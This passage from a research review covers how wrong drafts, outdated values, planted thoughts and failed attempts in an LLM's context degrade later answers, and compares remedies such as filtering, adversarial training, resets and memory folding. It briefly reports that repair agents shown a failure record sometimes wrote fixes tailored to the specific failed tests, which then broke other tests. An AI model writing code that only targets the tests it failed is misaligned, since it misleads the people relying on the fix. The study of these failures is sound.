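One remedy is to clean up the draft before the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, the model rewrote the draft to fix its mistakes, then solved the problem with the rewritten version in its context. In the second, the model planned a strategy without seeing the draft, kept only the steps of the draft that fitted the strategy, and solved the problem with those.

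Filtering the draft by a strategy was more reliable than rewriting it. On the GPQA questions, Nemotron-32B scored 66.8% with no draft and 49.4% with a wrong draft. Rewriting the draft left the score at 48.2%, while filtering raised it to 68.5%. A model that rewrites a draft has to read all of it first, so the draft can influence the rewriting too. But filtering didn't always work. On the programming problems, Qwen3-32B scored 62.9% with filtered drafts and 75.8% with no draft. Both methods at least double the computation.

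The other remedy is training. Cheng and colleagues built 80,000 examples for GPT-OSS-20B, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. In the examples with wrong drafts, the model's reasoning identified the error and then continued with a solution it had written from scratch, a pattern they called fallback behaviour. In the others, it confirmed that the draft was correct and reused the answer.

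After this training, the model's score with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three competitions. It remained below the clean-slate score on all four. The model also learned to set aside correct drafts, and its AIME 2024 score with a correct draft fell from 73.1% to 50.6%, about what it had originally scored with no draft. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised the scores with wrong drafts by 2 to 5 points.

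### Values that later ones replace

A draft is a long piece of reasoning, and some of it may be worth keeping even if the answer is wrong. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) uses a simpler test in which the old material has no value. The model reads a stream of words in 46 categories, such as tools and landforms. Each new word in a category replaces the previous one, and at the end the model must give the latest word in each category. If the stream lists "plunger", "ruler" and then "hammer" under tools, the right answer for that category is "hammer".

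Psychologists use similar tests to study proactive interference in people. In every model, accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points each time the number of replaced words doubled. The models' mistakes were mostly earlier words from the right category, though at high levels of interference they increasingly gave words that had never appeared. Human performance on such tasks usually levels off instead of continuing to fall.

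Wang and Sun then added instructions near the end of the stream, after most of the outdated words. One told the model to forget all the previous updates to a category. With 100 updates per category, this improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Wrong answers also clustered around the instruction. Models often gave one of the words just before it, as if the instruction had drawn attention to what they were supposed to forget. Asking a model to say where the answer would be didn't help. It could correctly say that the answer was at the end and then fail to give it.

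A fake conversation worked much better. Wang and Sun inserted a question from the user about the current words, an invented answer from the model, and a message from the user starting a new list. With this added, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. This may be because answers to a new question in ordinary text seldom come from a finished task, so a model that predicts text well should give the earlier list less weight. Accuracy still fell as the number of updates grew.

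### Later tests of interference

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) gave 39 models streams of the same kind and asked for either the first or the last value in each category. Every model remembered the first value better. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the last. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable tests.

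Larger models were better at recalling first values but not reliably better at recalling last ones. The reasoning model o1 scored 186 out of 188 for first values, one of the best scores, but only 22 for last values. GPT-5 scored 186 and 99, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Some of the low scores may not be due to interference, because the models gave no value at all in 43% of the errors on last values.

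These streams get longer with each update, so length could account for part of the decline. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, kept the length fixed and varied how many times the text replaced the value the model had to report. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect with no replacements but made more mistakes as their number grew, and 331 of its 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable.

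Guo and colleagues also tested the effect of labeling information as out of date. In conversations about a user's preferences, they repeated an old preference shortly before the question, and Qwen2.5-7B usually answered with an old preference. When the wording marked the repeated preference as out of date, such answers fell to 25.5%. In a related test, GPT-4o never answered with an old preference marked this way.

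Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple program, to predict the current value from Qwen's internal numbers. When Qwen answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 85%. This suggests that Qwen hadn't lost the current value, but it doesn't show that Qwen was using it.

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. Attention gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. In their simplified model, the chance of copying a value equals its weight. If the current value has score $s_c$ and the old values have scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, then

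$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + e^{s_1} + \cdots + e^{s_k}}.$$

If the current value gets ten times as much weight as any single old one, the model will choose it 91% of the time when there is one old value, half the time when there are ten, and 9% of the time when there are a hundred. An old value's weight can become negligible but never exactly zero. Real models have many layers that can correct one another, so the formula illustrates how old values can together outweigh the current one, but it doesn't predict how often they do.

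When Guo and colleagues shifted the attention of five small models from the old values to the current one, the models' accuracy rose by 45 to 79 percentage points, and they kept nearly all the answers that had been right before. This required a separate program that already had information about which value was current. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, instead trained a small network to recognise outdated entries and give them less weight. With this network, the model answered correctly 99.5% of the time at a low level of interference, while every alternative stayed below 18%. But Xie tested it only in a model with 793,000 parameters, which could barely do the task without it, so the result is little evidence about large models.

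More recent models have solved the simple version of the problem. After 256 old values, GPT-4o answered with an old value in 32 of 36 tests, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Guo and colleagues therefore gave newer models a harder task, with logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 places. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly reported the current contents in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though both got all 40 right when they saw only the final state. In nine of its failures, Opus ran out of room to answer. The model has to follow the old entries in these logs to work out where each item ended up, so the failures may come from difficulty tracing the moves rather than from an inability to ignore old values.

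### Failed fixes for real bugs

Programming agents run tests, so they usually find out when an attempt has failed. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) measured how often agents repeated a failed strategy, or a superficial variation on it, after a change in their environment. GPT-5.5 did this at least once in 10% of its runs and Grok-4.20 in 41%. After one repeat, GPT-5.5 immediately repeated the strategy again 9% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 50% of the time. The rates vary widely between models, but without a comparison with agents that didn't have the failure in context, we can't conclude that its presence caused the repeats.

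Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, made that comparison with real bugs in Python programs. When a model failed to fix a bug, they restored the original files and had it try again under several conditions. In one, it received only the original task. In the others, it also received a notice that the last attempt had failed, alone, with a record of the attempt, or with a lesson the model had written about it. The table shows how often the second attempt succeeded.

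| | Task only | Notice of failure | Notice and record | Notice and lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 28% | 31% | 43% | 37% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 48% | 41% | 58% | 47% |

Both models did best with the full record of a failed attempt. The only statistically significant difference in success was that GPT-5.4-mini did better with the record than with the notice alone. In a larger run with the same model, the success rate rose from 29.8% to 39.2% with the record, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 18.9 points. So the record may not have helped, but it is unlikely to have done much harm on average.

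This looks quite different from contextual drag, for several possible reasons. A record of a failed fix includes the test output, which is new information about the bug, while the label in Cheng and colleagues' experiment only marks an answer as wrong. The programming models are also newer than most that Cheng and colleagues tested. And in 81 of the 181 failures in the larger run, GPT-5.4-mini hadn't edited any of the program's source files, so there was often no bad fix to mislead it. The clearest effect of the record was to reduce the share of second attempts in which the model gave up without changing anything, from 31% to 14%.

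The record may have done harm that the main results don't show. Ye and colleagues ran each successful fix through the project's full set of tests. When models had seen the record, 11 of 71 fixes failed other tests that the official fix passes, compared with 3 of 54 when models had seen only the task. Reading how the last attempt failed may encourage a model to write code for the particular tests it failed. If only fixes without such failures count, the gain from the record shrinks from 9.4 points to 5.0. Each retry also followed a single failed attempt, so the experiment doesn't test what happens after a dozen failures in one session.

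## Whether reasoning and training cure the problem

These failures may disappear as language models develop. Developers usually teach a model to reason through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Each attempt normally starts from a clean statement of the problem. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, point out that such training doesn't explicitly teach a model when to distrust its context or how to recover from an error in it. If this gap in training causes the failures, developers can also train models on flawed contexts.

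Models may already have much of the ability they need to disregard bad results. Most models tested in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tended to leave errors in their own output uncorrected, but adding "Wait" after an error made them more likely to fix it. Reasoning models often write such words unprompted. The Qwen3 models that could still add correctly after a long run of wrong totals were also in reasoning mode. An optimist would therefore expect a model to learn to disregard bad results if it checks its work and has practised on histories that contain errors.

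### Thoughts planted in a chain of reasoning

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, wrote an unhelpful thought into a model's chain of thought and let the model continue from there. They used four kinds:

- rambling that contained no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
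- reasoning about the right question that led to a wrong answer.

The main tests used five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion weights, which had learned to reason by imitating a much larger model, DeepSeek R1. All four kinds of thought lowered their accuracy on mathematics, science and programming questions, in the worst case by 92% of a model's original accuracy. When Yang and colleagues tested the larger models separately, they nearly always identified unrelated thoughts as unrelated to the question, but they still followed such thoughts when these appeared in their own reasoning.

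Larger models were worse at recovering from a short irrelevant thought. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other families of reasoning models, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar pattern.

Checking didn't solve the problem. In 28 of 30 failures that Yang and colleagues read, the 70-billion-parameter model continued the unrelated line of thought. It re-examined its work in 29 of the 30, but only checked steps within that line of thought. Telling the models to look for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after a wrong solution or a full-length solution to an altered question, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

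Some of this damage may come from losing track of the question. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted 15 open-weight models by inserting the start of their reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that every model had always solved, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. Interruptions at the very beginning did the most harm. When they kept each model's opening paragraph, which usually restates the question, all but two models recovered more than 83.5% of the time.

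Skill at mathematics was a poor predictor of how often a model recovered from bad reasoning. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics scores of the 15 models but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. So progress on ordinary tests alone doesn't make a model better at setting bad reasoning aside.

### One wrong step

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) made much smaller changes. They had a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, then used another model to corrupt a detail, for example by turning 1.5 into 15 or multiplication into division. The first model then finished the solution. They also had every model continue from corrupted openings that a different model had written. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set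 of school-level word problems.

| Model | No corruption | Own opening corrupted | Another model's opening corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |

R1 lost only 7 points when its own opening was corrupted, while the other six models lost an average of 61.6. On harder competition problems, it lost only 2. This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view, although R1 was by far the largest model in the test. QwQ, the other reasoning model, recovered fairly well from errors in its own opening but badly from errors in another model's. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's checking depends on seeing its own style of writing. They also warn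 that errors like these may be unusually easy to spot.

A model that gets the right answer may or may not have noticed the error, so Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, distinguish three outcomes. In silent bypass, the model carries on as if the error weren't there and gets the right answer. In self-correction, it points out the error and fixes it. In error propagation, it follows the error to a wrong answer. Silent bypass comes closest to disregarding a result, because the error makes no visible difference.

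Jia and Mu took problems that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its solution and had it continue from there. They labelled the 21,238 results by keyword, then corrected the labels with an AI judge. The corrected labels were 45.3% silent bypass, 26.9% self-correction and 27.8% error propagation. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 mostly agreed with the error propagation labels, but they counted many of the self-corrections as silent bypass, so the true rate of self-correction is probably lower.

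Errors propagated more often on harder problems. The rate was 3.9% on GSM8K, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of difficult reasoning problems. The last figure is probably too high, since human labellers found propagation in 24% of a random sample of these problems, compared with 44% according to the study's labels. But when Jia and Mu made the same kind of change to numbers in easier and harder arithmetic, the error propagated in 3.9% of the GSM8K cases and 64.5% of the cases with long calculations.

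One likely reason is that a model can do an easy sum without relying on its written steps, but needs them for a long calculation. If so, disregarding a wrong step will be hardest on the tasks where written reasoning is most useful. Training can reduce the problem, though. In R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model, errors propagated in 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases on the same three sets, but these figures come from a smaller and differently filtered sample.

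The results of the two studies of corrupted steps are hard to reconcile. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.8% to 12.1% in Silver and colleagues' experiment, while the smaller Gemma model that Jia and Mu tested almost always recovered on the same benchmark. Silver and colleagues also found that models kept a larger share of their accuracy on harder problems. The researchers chose and placed the errors differently, but it isn't clear that this explains such a large gap. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

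### Answers already in the conversation

Nam and colleagues found that wrong answers in the conversation lowered accuracy on problems about shapes and had a similar effect on coding problems. In coding, the three commercial models lost an average of 40% of their original accuracy, though the researchers tested each model only on problems it had failed on its first try.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote less varied programs after seeing a correct one several times. Replies also became less varied when there was no correct answer to copy. In 50 attempts at a question on a controversial topic, Gemini 2.5 Pro normally gave about 49 different replies, but only about 8 after seeing one of its replies five times.

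On a multiple-choice test, the small models settled on wrong answers about as firmly as on correct ones. Nam and colleagues measured the spread of a model's answers on a scale from 0, when it always picks the same option, to 2, when it picks all four equally often. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.58 with no earlier answers, 0.07 after two correct ones and 0.09 after two wrong ones.

### Practice on bad histories

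Nam and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three small models. They put made-up wrong answers into the training conversations and rewarded the models for answering correctly anyway. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy by 43% when the wrong answers appeared as the model's own earlier replies, and by 60% when they appeared as a user's suggestion.

These gains don't mean that the models reached their clean-slate level. The table covers the four tests that Nam and colleagues didn't use for training. Each cell gives the original model's score with no earlier answers, then the trained model's score after three wrong answers.

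| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 45.1 / 16.9 | 28.4 / 17.0 | 65.7 / 62.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.8 / 22.2 | 13.6 / 33.8 | 40.9 / 17.7 |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 70.0 / 62.2 | 43.4 / 61.8 | 61.9 / 62.5 |
| People's motives (MotiveBench) | 59.3 / 56.7 | 38.1 / 57.1 | 67.4 / 62.1 |

The trained models matched or beat the clean-slate score in only four of the twelve comparisons, three of them with Gemma. Gemma may not have learned to disregard the wrong answers, even in those three. In a separate test, the trained Gemma model scored 14.1% on the science questions with no earlier answers, less than half its score after three wrong ones. Guessing among the three remaining options would give about 33%, so it may have learned to avoid whatever answer it had just read. That would help when the earlier answer is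 always wrong but hurt when it is right.

The training also did little for models that read their own real attempts. After three attempts in a row, models trained on synthetic errors scored within about two points of ordinarily trained models in five of six comparisons. Nam and colleagues note that such a model must overcome its earlier mistakes and also solve a problem it may not be able to solve.

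Training on partial solutions has brought models closer to their clean-slate performance. In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) started two Qwen3 models partway through wrong solutions written by a weaker model, adjusting the length of each opening to keep the problem challenging but solvable. On ordinary tests, the models scored about 2 to 2.6 points higher than after the same reinforcement learning without wrong openings.

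Xu and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model lost when it started from the first fifth of a wrong solution. When a weaker model had written the opening, the loss averaged 6.9 points over all of training but only 3.9 points near the end. When the opening came from the model's own earlier failures, the loss averaged 14.9 points over all of training but only 2.2 near the end. By then the models had nearly learned to disregard a bad start, at least on the problems they were practising, although the first fifth of a wrong solution may not contain a mistake yet.

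Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues train one model in two roles. The model solves a problem correctly. Then, as the "polluter", it rewrites a short passage of the solution to introduce an error, and earns a reward if the error leads to a wrong answer. As the "agent", it continues from the altered passage and earns a reward for a right answer. As the agent gets better at recovering, the polluter has to find more effective errors. The agent rarely recovers at first, so the model also learns from short repairs that it wrote with both the original and altered passages in view. Li and colleagues report that four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights recovered better from errors after this training and were often more accurate on problems without inserted errors.

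### Distrusting good work

A model that learns to distrust its history may also throw away correct work. Cheng and colleagues found this when they trained GPT-OSS-20B to set wrong drafts aside. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, measured the cost more directly in a version of R1-Distill with 1.5 billion weights. They collected problems that the model nearly always solved, found its rare failures and trained it to reach the right answer from part of a failed solution. They then tested it on 131 other problems, with these percentages of right answers:

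| | No opening | First 30% of a wrong solution | First 30% of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| **After training** | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |

Training cut the loss from a wrong opening from 12.0 points to 6.5, but it also cut the gain from a correct one from 20.0 points to 12.1. A model with free disposal would lose nothing from wrong openings and could still use correct ones. This model seems to have learned, in part, to rely less on all openings, whether correct or wrong.

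Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often earlier work is right. If a share $r$ of the openings is correct, the trained model's advantage in percentage points is

$$8.6(1-r)-4.8r,$$

which is positive when $r$ is below about 64%. The original model solved about half of these problems, so the training would probably help it when it continued its own work. A model whose earlier work is nearly always right could lose from the same trade.

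Better mathematical ability alone doesn't explain the improvement. Kim and colleagues trained another copy of the model on new medium-difficulty problems, without failed openings. Its ordinary accuracy was about the same, but it lost 16.9 points when given a wrong opening and gained 19.1 when given a correct one.

Models can also turn correct answers into wrong ones without any such training. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models reviewed their own answers without a reasoning mode. They made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had mistakenly criticised it. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, where more answers were correct to begin with.

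Recovering from misleading reasoning and using correct reasoning don't have to conflict. Li and Goyal gave models the start of a stronger model's correct reasoning on mathematics problems they could hardly ever solve. On a set of problems that all the tested models found too hard, none solved more than 9.2% with this help. Li and Goyal then used ordinary reinforcement learning on two small models trained to imitate AM-Thinking-32B. Recovery from misleading reasoning improved by 15 to 29 points, and use of correct reasoning by about 8 points. They suggest that imitation shows a model only successful solutions, while reinforcement learning lets it make mistakes and rewards it for recovering.

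### Newer models

The averages for commercial models combine very different results. On Nam and colleagues' problems about shapes, two wrong answers in the conversation lowered the scores of two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 (from 45.6% to 16.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 64.9% to 38.1%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, fell only from 84.6% to 79.3%, though a wrong suggestion from the user lowered its score to 68.6%. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 also lost little accuracy when it read wrong draft solutions to competition problems.

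These models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides age, so they are weak evidence of a trend. The repair experiments with GPT-5.4 would also fit such a trend, since a record of a failed fix did little harm and may have helped. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still made many mistakes when working through long logs full of outdated entries, perhaps because the logs were hard to follow.

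The newest commercial models are harder to test for recovery from planted thoughts. Yang and colleagues couldn't include OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because outsiders had no access to those models' thinking. Their experiments therefore can't directly compare R1's strong recovery with that of a commercial counterpart.

A more accurate model can still be influenced by its history. Nam and colleagues asked models for yes-or-no opinions on controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally departed from its usual opinion in 4% of its answers, but this rose to 40% when the conversation showed it giving the opposite opinion twice. In the same situation, the figure was 21% for GPT-4.1 and 23% for Gemini. Some of this may be a reasonable attempt to stay consistent. But the kind of reinforcement learning described here needs answers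 that a program can check, so it may do less to make models independent of their earlier output on questions with no single right answer.

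## Erasing the record and starting again

Training has made some models better at recovering from bad results, but programmers can also use software's ability to copy its state, branch from an earlier copy and delete unwanted data. An agent that cannot ignore a result can therefore remove it. Claude Code saves a checkpoint each time the user sends a message. Anthropic suggests telling the model to try something risky and returning to a checkpoint if it fails, and advises users to treat separate sessions like branches of a project. It also says that a clean session with a better request "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections.

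A long session usually contains useful work as well as mistakes, and it can be hard to delete the mistakes without also deleting the work.

### Leaving out past replies

The bluntest method is to delete everything the model has said and keep only what the user said. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tried this on real conversations between people and chatbots. Four models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply under five conditions:

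- with the full conversation
- with a placeholder instead of each earlier reply
- with a one-sentence summary of each earlier reply
- with only the last exchange before the user's new message
- with only the new message.

GPT-5 then compared the replies. Those based on one-sentence summaries were often as good as those based on the full conversation, and sometimes better. Omitting the earlier replies lowered quality a little, and deleting everything lowered it a lot. Models could do without so much of the record partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

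Huang and colleagues also estimated how often earlier replies do harm. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for context pollution, meaning errors, invented facts or habits of style that carry over from one reply to later ones. It found pollution in 104 replies, or 14.3%. Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier idea after the user had asked for something else. In one conversation, the user had received code that used a method called UMAP and asked for t-SNE instead. GPT-5.2 kept a setting from the old code, which introduced a bug.

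The 14% figure depends on labels from an AI model, Haiku. Huang and colleagues checked some of the flagged replies by hand, which can catch false alarms but not cases that Haiku missed.

They then tested whether the length of the conversation caused the pollution. For 96 of the flagged replies, they replaced everything GPT-5.2 had said earlier with unrelated text of the same length and had the model answer again. Haiku found no pollution in the new replies. Length alone is therefore an unlikely cause, but this result was almost certain because the model could no longer see its earlier mistakes and copy them. Some of the replies might also have been clean on a second try with the original conversation. In one new reply, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", so it had mistaken the filler for its own work.

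### Restating the task

Omission works best when the user's messages contain everything the model needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a more selective program called AC3. Before each reply, a second model, the analyser, reads only the user's messages and writes a single statement of the task. It then compares the first model's work with that statement. If it finds a problem, AC3 resets the conversation, keeping only the statement, a note of any earlier work the analyser judged correct, and the user's latest message.

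The main test used problems in mathematics, programming, database queries and function calls. A simulated user revealed each problem a piece at a time, which tends to make models guess the missing details and then stick to their guesses. The researchers compared resets with the full conversation in 36 combinations of model, type of problem and earlier conversation. Resets did better in 33 of them, with an average gain of 15.9 percentage points.

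The test conditions favoured resets because the researchers had chosen problems that a model often failed, and because the user's messages always contained the whole problem between them, so deleting the model's replies lost nothing essential. The choice of problems doesn't explain all of the gain. Resets raised the score from 56.1% to 75.7% on a full set of 107 database problems, and from 83% to 92% on 100 programming problems. The gain in mathematics is more doubtful, because the analyser had already written the answer into its notes in 47% of cases, and resets made no significant difference in the rest.

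It is also unclear how much of the gain came from erasing. In another condition, AC3 added the same analysis to the conversation without deleting anything. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three models in the main test.

| Model | Full conversation | Past replies omitted | Analysis added, nothing deleted | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
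| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.3 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 74.3 |

Deleting the old replies added at most 1.4 points to what the analysis had achieved. Once these models had a clear statement of what the user wanted and where they had gone wrong, they could mostly disregard their earlier replies. The models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment had less help, since they learned only that a draft's answer was wrong. Erasing seems to have mattered more for the smaller GPT-5-mini. It scored 4 to 16 points higher with a reset than with the added analysis on three types of problem, and 5 points lower on mathematics, but each figure comes from a single run.

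Deleting an agent's replies lowers its performance much more when it uses tools. In a simulation of telephone company customer support, the results of the agent's checks appeared only in its own turns. With those turns omitted, all three models scored 0%, because they repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps. They scored 58 to 72% with resets and 68 to 79% with the full record. The simulation had only 19 tasks, which each model attempted three times, and the difference between resets and the full record was not statistically significant.

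### A formula for retrying

An agent that fails a task can try again with the failed attempt in its context or with a clean one. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a simple model of the choice. Let $p_0$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds with a clean context, and $p_1$ the chance that it succeeds with a failed attempt in the context. An agent that keeps its failures will fail $K$ times in a row only if its first attempt fails and then the other $K-1$ do too, which has probability $(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$. Its chance of succeeding within $K$ attempts is therefore

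$$P_{\text{kept}} = p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right].$$

If the agent clears its context before each retry, and the attempts are independent, the chance is

$$P_{\text{cleared}} = 1-(1-p_0)^K.$$

Yang applies this to a coding agent with $p_0 = 0.761$ and $p_1 = 0.113$. If the agent keeps its failures in the context, three attempts all fail with probability $0.239 \times 0.887^2 \approx 0.188$, so it succeeds with probability 0.812. If it starts each attempt with a clean context, all three fail with probability $0.239^3 \approx 0.014$, and it succeeds with probability 0.986. If each attempt consists of eight steps that must all go right, these figures imply that a failed attempt in the context makes an error at each step about seven times as likely.

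However, the advantage of clearing the context follows from Yang's assumption that $p_1$ is lower than $p_0$, and it holds for any number of retries. If a record of the failure helped the agent, $p_1$ would be higher than the chance of success on a clean retry, and the same reasoning would favour keeping the record. Ye and colleagues' results with GPT-5.4-mini suggest, though not conclusively, that the record can help.

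Yang did not measure $p_1$ either. The figures come from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, which covers the company's own coding agent and its results on 500 real programming problems. The agent solved 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang chose the value of $p_1$ that makes the formula give 81.2%, so the close match between the formula and the data is not evidence for the model. Verdent says the three attempts were consecutive, but does not say whether the agent could read its earlier attempts during the later ones.

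The same figures are easy to explain without contamination. Suppose the agent can never solve 18.8% of the problems, and solves each of the others 93.7% of the time. It will then solve $0.812 \times 0.937 \approx 76.1\%$ on the first attempt, and nearly all of the 81.2% it is able to solve within three attempts. If so, clearing the context would make no difference.

In general, if an agent's chance of success $p$ varies from problem to problem, then for clean and independent attempts

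$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^K\big] \;\le\; 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^K.$$

The left-hand side is the share of problems the agent will solve within $K$ attempts. The right-hand side is the share predicted by treating all problems as equally hard. They differ because the problems that remain after a failed attempt are mostly hard ones.

Differences in difficulty between problems can have a large effect on retry results. Yang also gives figures for two coding agents that started afresh on each attempt. USEagent solved 33.2% of its problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, but would have been expected to solve 86.7% within five if all the problems were equally hard. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with an expected 79.0%. These shortfalls of 37 and 35 points are about twice the 17-point shortfall that Yang attributes to contamination in Verdent's agent. Yang explains them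 by some problems remaining hard on every attempt, which could equally explain Verdent's figures. Measuring the effect of contamination would require retrying problems the agent had just failed, both with and without the record, as Ye and colleagues did.

### Lessons lost with the mistakes

An agent that starts again from the same context may make the same mistake, as Gumaan's small models did when he deleted their failed actions. Users can avoid this by following Anthropic's advice to begin the new session with a more specific request that includes what they learned from the old one. An agent working alone needs another way to keep what it learned.

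*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for an agent to keep track of its earlier attempts. The agents made 50 or 100 attempts at the same task and received a score after each one. Some tasks were machine learning competitions, and others were to make programs run faster on graphics chips. The context held only 32,000 tokens, which was too few for a full record of every attempt. The baseline agent kept its most recent attempts in full and lost the rest. A second agent used compaction, which merges older material into one running summary. A third used folding, which reduces each attempt to a short note of what the agent tried and how it turned out. This agent could read all of its notes and open the full record of any attempt that looked relevant.

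Folding gave the best results with all three models on both kinds of task. It improved on the baseline by an average of 8.6%, compared with 0.3% for compaction. With the baseline, for example, programs written by GPT-6 Luna ran 1.46 times as fast as the standard version. They ran 1.47 times as fast with compaction and 1.74 times as fast with folding.

Folding's advantage appeared only after the agents had built up some history. In the first tenth of the attempts, about 35% set a new best score under each of the three methods. After that, the rate was 12.0% with folding, 10.2% with the baseline and 9.7% with compaction. With folding, the agent could see an average of 42.0 past attempts, compared with 6.2 for the baseline, in a context about a third smaller. Folding and compaction used about the same number of tokens, so the form of the record mattered as well as its length.

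These results are consistent with the evidence that bad drafts do harm. The agent sees a reliable score for each attempt, and a short note leaves out most of the reasoning that might mislead it on the next one. But Tam and colleagues didn't test an agent that forgot everything, or one with enough room to keep every attempt in full, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of remembering more attempts from the benefit of seeing less of each one.

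The agents also wrote themselves general lessons, and deleting some of these helped. An agent that dropped any lesson it hadn't used for five attempts did 4.1% better on average than one that kept them all. On one set of tasks, it finished with 31 lessons instead of 312. An agent can follow this rule without judging whether a lesson is true, but the rule could delete a sound lesson that hadn't been needed recently.

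### Summaries that keep the mistake

A summary can preserve errors from the conversation it condenses. The researchers who built AC3 also had a model summarize the conversation faithfully, without asking it to look for mistakes. On the 107 database problems, the score fell from 56.1% with the full conversation to between 47.7% and 53.3%, depending on the version, though these drops were not statistically significant. None of the 340 summaries they examined pointed out an error, so a wrong guess about what the user wanted could pass into the summary as if it were settled.

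Huang and colleagues' one-sentence summaries worked much better, perhaps because a single sentence has little room for the details of a mistake. The summaries also came from ordinary conversations, where earlier replies were often harmless, whereas AC3's test concentrated on conversations where early guesses were likely to be wrong.

An error carried into a summary can be harder to correct than one in the full record. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORAL, a system for agents that answer questions by searching the web. The agent writes its plan and the facts it has verified into a separate memory, and it can clear everything else from its context when it chooses. With these tools, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 30.7% of 150 very hard questions, compared with 22.7% without them.

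Zhu and colleagues then altered some of the stored facts in runs that had otherwise succeeded. While the search results behind a fact were still in the context, the agent often noticed that something was wrong. If it had cleared its context since storing the fact, it never recovered, because the evidence that could have exposed the error was gone. The test was informal, and Zhu and colleagues don't say how many runs they altered, but the result makes sense. They suggest storing a pointer to the evidence with each fact so that the agent can look it up again and check.

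In the same experiments, agents cleared their context about twice as often in runs that failed as in runs that succeeded. Clearing it may not have caused the failures, because runs that are going badly produce more clutter, which gives the agent more reason to clear its context.

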